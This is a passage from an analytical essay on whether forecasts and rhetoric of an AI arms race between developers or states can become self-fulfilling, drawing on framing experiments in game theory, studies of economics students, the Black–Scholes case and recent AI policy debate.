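An analyst can describe a race without defending it and still help to cause one. Someone who deplored racing could publish a neutral report forecasting that China would race, and an American official who read it could decide to race in response. Sociologists call the effect of a model on the behaviour it describes "performativity".

### How a forecast could make itself true

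In Alder and Birch's coordination game, a developer does better by holding back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose Alder is 75 per cent sure. Its average payoff is 5 from holding back and 4.75 from racing, so it holds back. Then an analyst publishes a report that calls the contest a prisoner's dilemma, and Alder's confidence drops to 60 per cent. Its average payoff is now 4.4 from holding back and 4.6 from racing, so it races. If Birch reacts in the same way, each developer gets 4 instead of the 6 it would have got had both held back, and the report looks accurate even though its payoffs were wrong.

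The report can lead Alder to race even if Alder does not believe it. Suppose Alder starts out 90 per cent sure that Birch will not race and knows that the analyst is mistaken, but sees a 30 per cent chance that Birch will believe the report and race. Alder's confidence that Birch will not race then falls to 63 per cent, and Alder races.

A forecast can create a lasting race only if mutual racing was already one of several stable outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, both developers would have raced without the forecast. In chicken, a developer that is sure its rival will race does best to hold back, so developers who believed the forecast would not race.

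### One game, two names

Experimenters have tested whether words alone can shift behaviour in this way. In a study published in 2004, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a seven-round prisoner's dilemma. They called it the "Wall Street Game" for some players and the "Community Game" for others, but kept the rules the same. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), a review of such experiments, lists 48 players in this one and a cooperation rate 34.6 percentage points higher under the name "Community". People who tried to predict choices from the players' reputations did no better than chance and greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

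In 2012, Ellingsen and colleagues ran a larger, single-round experiment with 448 players and found a gap of 18.5 points. The gap vanished when one player moved first and the other saw that move before replying. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in both versions, so the game's name probably changed what players expected of each other.

Expectations mattered in this experiment, though in a prisoner's dilemma they should not. The payoffs counted only money, and many people would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates. That preference made the game a coordination game for them.

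Later results are mixed. Of the eleven experiments in the 2023 review, several found no clear effect, and two found somewhat less cooperation under "Community". In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), contributions were higher under "Wall Street", but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for players' beliefs. Results may differ partly because a word has different associations in different places. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) describes an experiment in which the German word for community raised contributions in Switzerland but lowered them in Germany, where the word has negative associations because of its history. The word "race" may likewise have different effects in Beijing and Washington.

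Leaving out the name does not solve the problem, because readers of a "mathematically neutral" model may still supply their own picture of the contest. Eriksson and Strimling described a game in which four people each decide how much of 100 units to put into a shared pot. When the game had no name, 61 per cent of readers thought of teamwork, and they said they would put in 56 units on average, compared with 45 for everyone else. Other readers saw the same game with a name, and offered 57 units in the "Teamwork Game" and 41 in the "Paying Taxes Game". The money was imaginary, and when Eriksson and Strimling repeated the test with real payments, the gap between the two names was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

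### Learning that defection is rational

The terms game theorists use may affect how people play more than a game's name does. In *Self-interested behaviour as a social norm*, Buchter, Mønsted and Lehmann (2020) randomly assigned people to different explanations of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. One group learned that game theorists call it "rational" to maximise one's own reward by defecting. Another learned that they call it "optimal" to maximise the players' combined wealth by cooperating, and a third learned neither term. Among the 733 people who were not students of economics or related subjects, the "rational" group defected more than the group that learned neither term, and the "optimal" group defected less.

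In a follow-up with 200 people, Buchter and colleagues asked players what they expected before each round. Players who had learned that defection was rational were less likely to expect cooperation. In the first round, 88.2 per cent of those who expected cooperation, and thought their partner expected it of them, chose to cooperate, compared with 11.2 per cent of those who expected defection on both sides. Because players were randomly assigned, there is good evidence that the wording changed both expectations and choices. It is less certain that the expectations caused the choices, because someone who has already decided to defect may say that everyone else will.

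Buchter and colleagues then simulated players with these habits on a network of Facebook friendships among Copenhagen students. When about 30 per cent of the players behaved like the group that had learned "rational" defection, the network could end in either cooperation or defection. At much higher shares, cooperation disappeared. If real groups behaved like this, a model could change the outcome without persuading most people.

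A longer-lasting effect might show up in economics students. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play one-off prisoner's dilemmas for a few dollars. Over 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4 per cent of the time and other students 38.8 per cent. After allowing for sex, year of study and the version of the game, Frank and colleagues put the gap at about 17 percentage points. The gap almost vanished when students could promise each other to cooperate, although nobody could enforce the promises.

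Pessimism about other people explains only part of the gap. In a separate questionnaire, 30 of 31 economics students and 36 of 41 others said they would defect if they were sure their partner would. But 58 per cent of the economics students said they would defect even if they were sure their partner would cooperate, compared with 34 per cent of the others.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996), in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, argued that economics training encourages the view that people are selfish, that people who hold this view expect others to defect, and that people who expect defection defect themselves. The first claim is doubtful, because selfish students may be more likely to choose economics. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, reached that conclusion from students' donations at the University of Zurich. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues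 (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, tested 207 students at the start and end of a semester, using a nutrition class for comparison. They found that a microeconomics course had no discernible effect on students' selfishness or on how selfish they thought others were. The economics students were already slightly less generous at the start of the semester.

A short lesson just before a decision may influence that decision more than a whole course does. In *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) had 276 students play several games, read one of three randomly assigned lessons and play again. The table shows how often the students defected in the prisoner's dilemma.

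| Lesson | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How a self-interested player should choose | 59% | 82% |
| How people chose in earlier experiments | 57% | 73% |
| How economists design such games | 63% | 74% |

Defection rose in every group. It rose 12 points more after the first lesson than after the third, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among students who had shown that they understood the game, the difference was 16 points, which is significant. The second lesson, which only described behaviour, made no clear difference, perhaps because students learned that others had played much as they did. The first lesson was advice under the heading "how to play", so some students may have thought they were supposed to follow it.

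An official who reads a briefing just before a negotiation is in a similar position, and the briefing may well recommend a "rational" choice. But the official also has intelligence reports, colleagues who disagree and far more at stake than $20. These experiments make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show that it operates in governments.

### The formula that traders helped to make true

The classic case of performativity comes from finance. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price. In 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, economists published the Black–Scholes–Merton model, which gives a formula for what an option should cost. The formula came to fit market prices very well. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, argues that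 this was partly because people used it.

When an option cost more than the formula implied, traders who trusted the formula could sell it and protect themselves by trading the underlying share. Their selling pushed the option's price down. Markets also moved closer to the model's assumptions. Economists had helped to create the options market by making it respectable. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) reports that many modern derivatives, the family of contracts that includes options, were illegal as recently as 1970.

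The effect had limits. After the stock market crash of October 1987, option prices departed from the formula in a lasting way. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, notes that MacKenzie rejects the "crude claim" that any formula could have become true if enough authority had backed it. Healy also warns against a trivial version of the claim, in which people "perform" every economic theory because markets exist only through people's actions. The interesting claim is that prices would have been different without this particular theory.

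A trader who relies on a bad formula tends to lose money, which is a reason to drop it. A state that races because of a bad model may get no such correction, because its rival races too, which makes the model seem right. On the other hand, traders consulted the formula constantly and acted on its exact figures, while few officials have used a model of an AI race that way.

### Race talk in AI policy

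Most critics of the AI race have focused on its rhetoric, which reaches far more people than the mathematical models do. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that an actual race could lead to cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and that talk of a race carried its own risks. They looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration instead. ÓhÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

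In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) examines the argument that a country must give up safety rules to win. The argument assumes that a lead would last, that rules slow innovation, and that going faster without them makes a country more secure, and Abiri disputes all three. The measured gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, which is evidence against a lasting lead. Abiri thinks the argument survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

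If that is right, talk of a race may be more of an excuse than a cause, and companies that could no longer use it against regulation would find another argument. The race argument doesn't always succeed, either. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said that America would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, make the strongest causal claim. They call the race a possible "hyperstition", an idea that comes true because people act on it. A government that thinks it is in a race spends more on AI, they argue, which alarms its rival and may set off a security dilemma, in which each side takes the other's spending as proof that the race is real. As examples of race language in government, they quote the White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", and Defense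 Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that there is little to win, because AI has no finish line and knowledge leaks out. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and DeepSeek matched the approach within four months. In RAND's model, leaks like this make a coordination game more likely because they raise the payoff for coming second. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft, have stayed exclusive for decades, but they think AI spreads more easily because it depends less on factories and craft knowledge.

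The quotations show that officials justify decisions by referring to a race, but not that they would have decided differently without the word "race". Arbel and Tokson partly acknowledge this when they write that a race gives laboratories either real pressure to neglect safety or a "convenient alibi" for doing so. Exposing a race as a fiction also may not end it. Once both states are racing in a coordination game, a state that realizes the story is false still does best to race until it believes that its rival has realized this too.

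Grace distinguishes between whether people are racing and whether racing serves their interests. In Grace's example, cities hurry to drag giant wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this is a poor reason to join them. The comparison is imperfect because a Trojan horse endangers only the city that admits it, whereas a rival's uncontrolled AI could harm everyone. But the distinction still holds, and it matters because people use "it's a race" to excuse harming others and to justify giving up on coordination.

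Analysts can make the same mistake. If they see two states racing and infer that each must prefer to race, they will model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. But mutual racing is just as stable in a coordination game, so they cannot tell from the behaviour alone which game the states are playing. If an official then races because of the analysts' model, that will seem to confirm it.

### Would silence be safer?

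Defenders can point out that rivalry is much older than the models. The British memorandum of 1903 on the Seistan railway ranked the outcomes of a contest with Russia some 40 years before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. The Americans who overestimated Soviet missiles in the 1950s also didn't need game theory to be frightened.

Hiding a real incentive to defect would also be dangerous. If Alder mistook a prisoner's dilemma for a coordination game and held back while Birch raced, it would get 2 instead of 4. If both developers mistook a coordination game for a prisoner's dilemma and raced, each would get 4 instead of 6. Neither error is clearly safer, so caution alone cannot justify slanting the analysis in either direction. Frank and colleagues considered a similar defence of economics teaching, that economists are only pointing out an unpleasant truth. They replied that this may be false,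 because cooperators can often recognise each other and do better together than defectors do. That reply is weaker for states, which find it harder to choose their partners.

Katzke and Futerman, Roussel and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh all describe conditions under which restraint is stable. If a forecast of racing can produce a race, a believable forecast of restraint might help to prevent one, but the two effects are unlikely to be equal. Suppose a forecast has an even chance of persuading each of two states to act on it, independently, and that a race begins as soon as one state races. A forecast of racing would then start a race 75 per cent of the time, while a forecast of restraint would produce mutual restraint only 25 per cent of the time, if an unpersuaded state would race.

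### What would count as evidence?

To show that a model changed a decision, a historian would need a case in which officials' expectations changed while the rivalry stayed the same. The best records would be estimates of the rival's likely behaviour from before and after officials read the model, or successive drafts that show officials dropping the option of mutual restraint. If the rival had just expanded its programme, the expansion would explain the change at least as well as the model. Timing can show that a model had no influence on a decision. For example, Amodei called for a slowdown before Fudenberg and Koh's paper on pacing appeared, so its publication cannot have prompted the call. If officials first cite a model after they have decided, they are probably using it to justify the decision.

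Researchers could go further with an experiment that gives officials, or experienced players of war games, the same facts and the payoffs of a coordination game, and varies only the briefing. One group would read that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, another that it is a coordination game, and a third would get no name for it. Everyone would estimate the chance that the other side will hold back, and then choose whether to race or hold back themselves. If the first group gave lower estimates and raced more often than the others, the description would have caused the difference.

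Some participants should see the rival's choice before making their own, as in the experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues. If the effect vanished for them, it would have come from expectations about the rival rather than a new desire to win. The researchers should also repeat the test some weeks later, with intelligence reports and dissenting advisers, because an effect that lasts only minutes would matter little to a policy that takes years.
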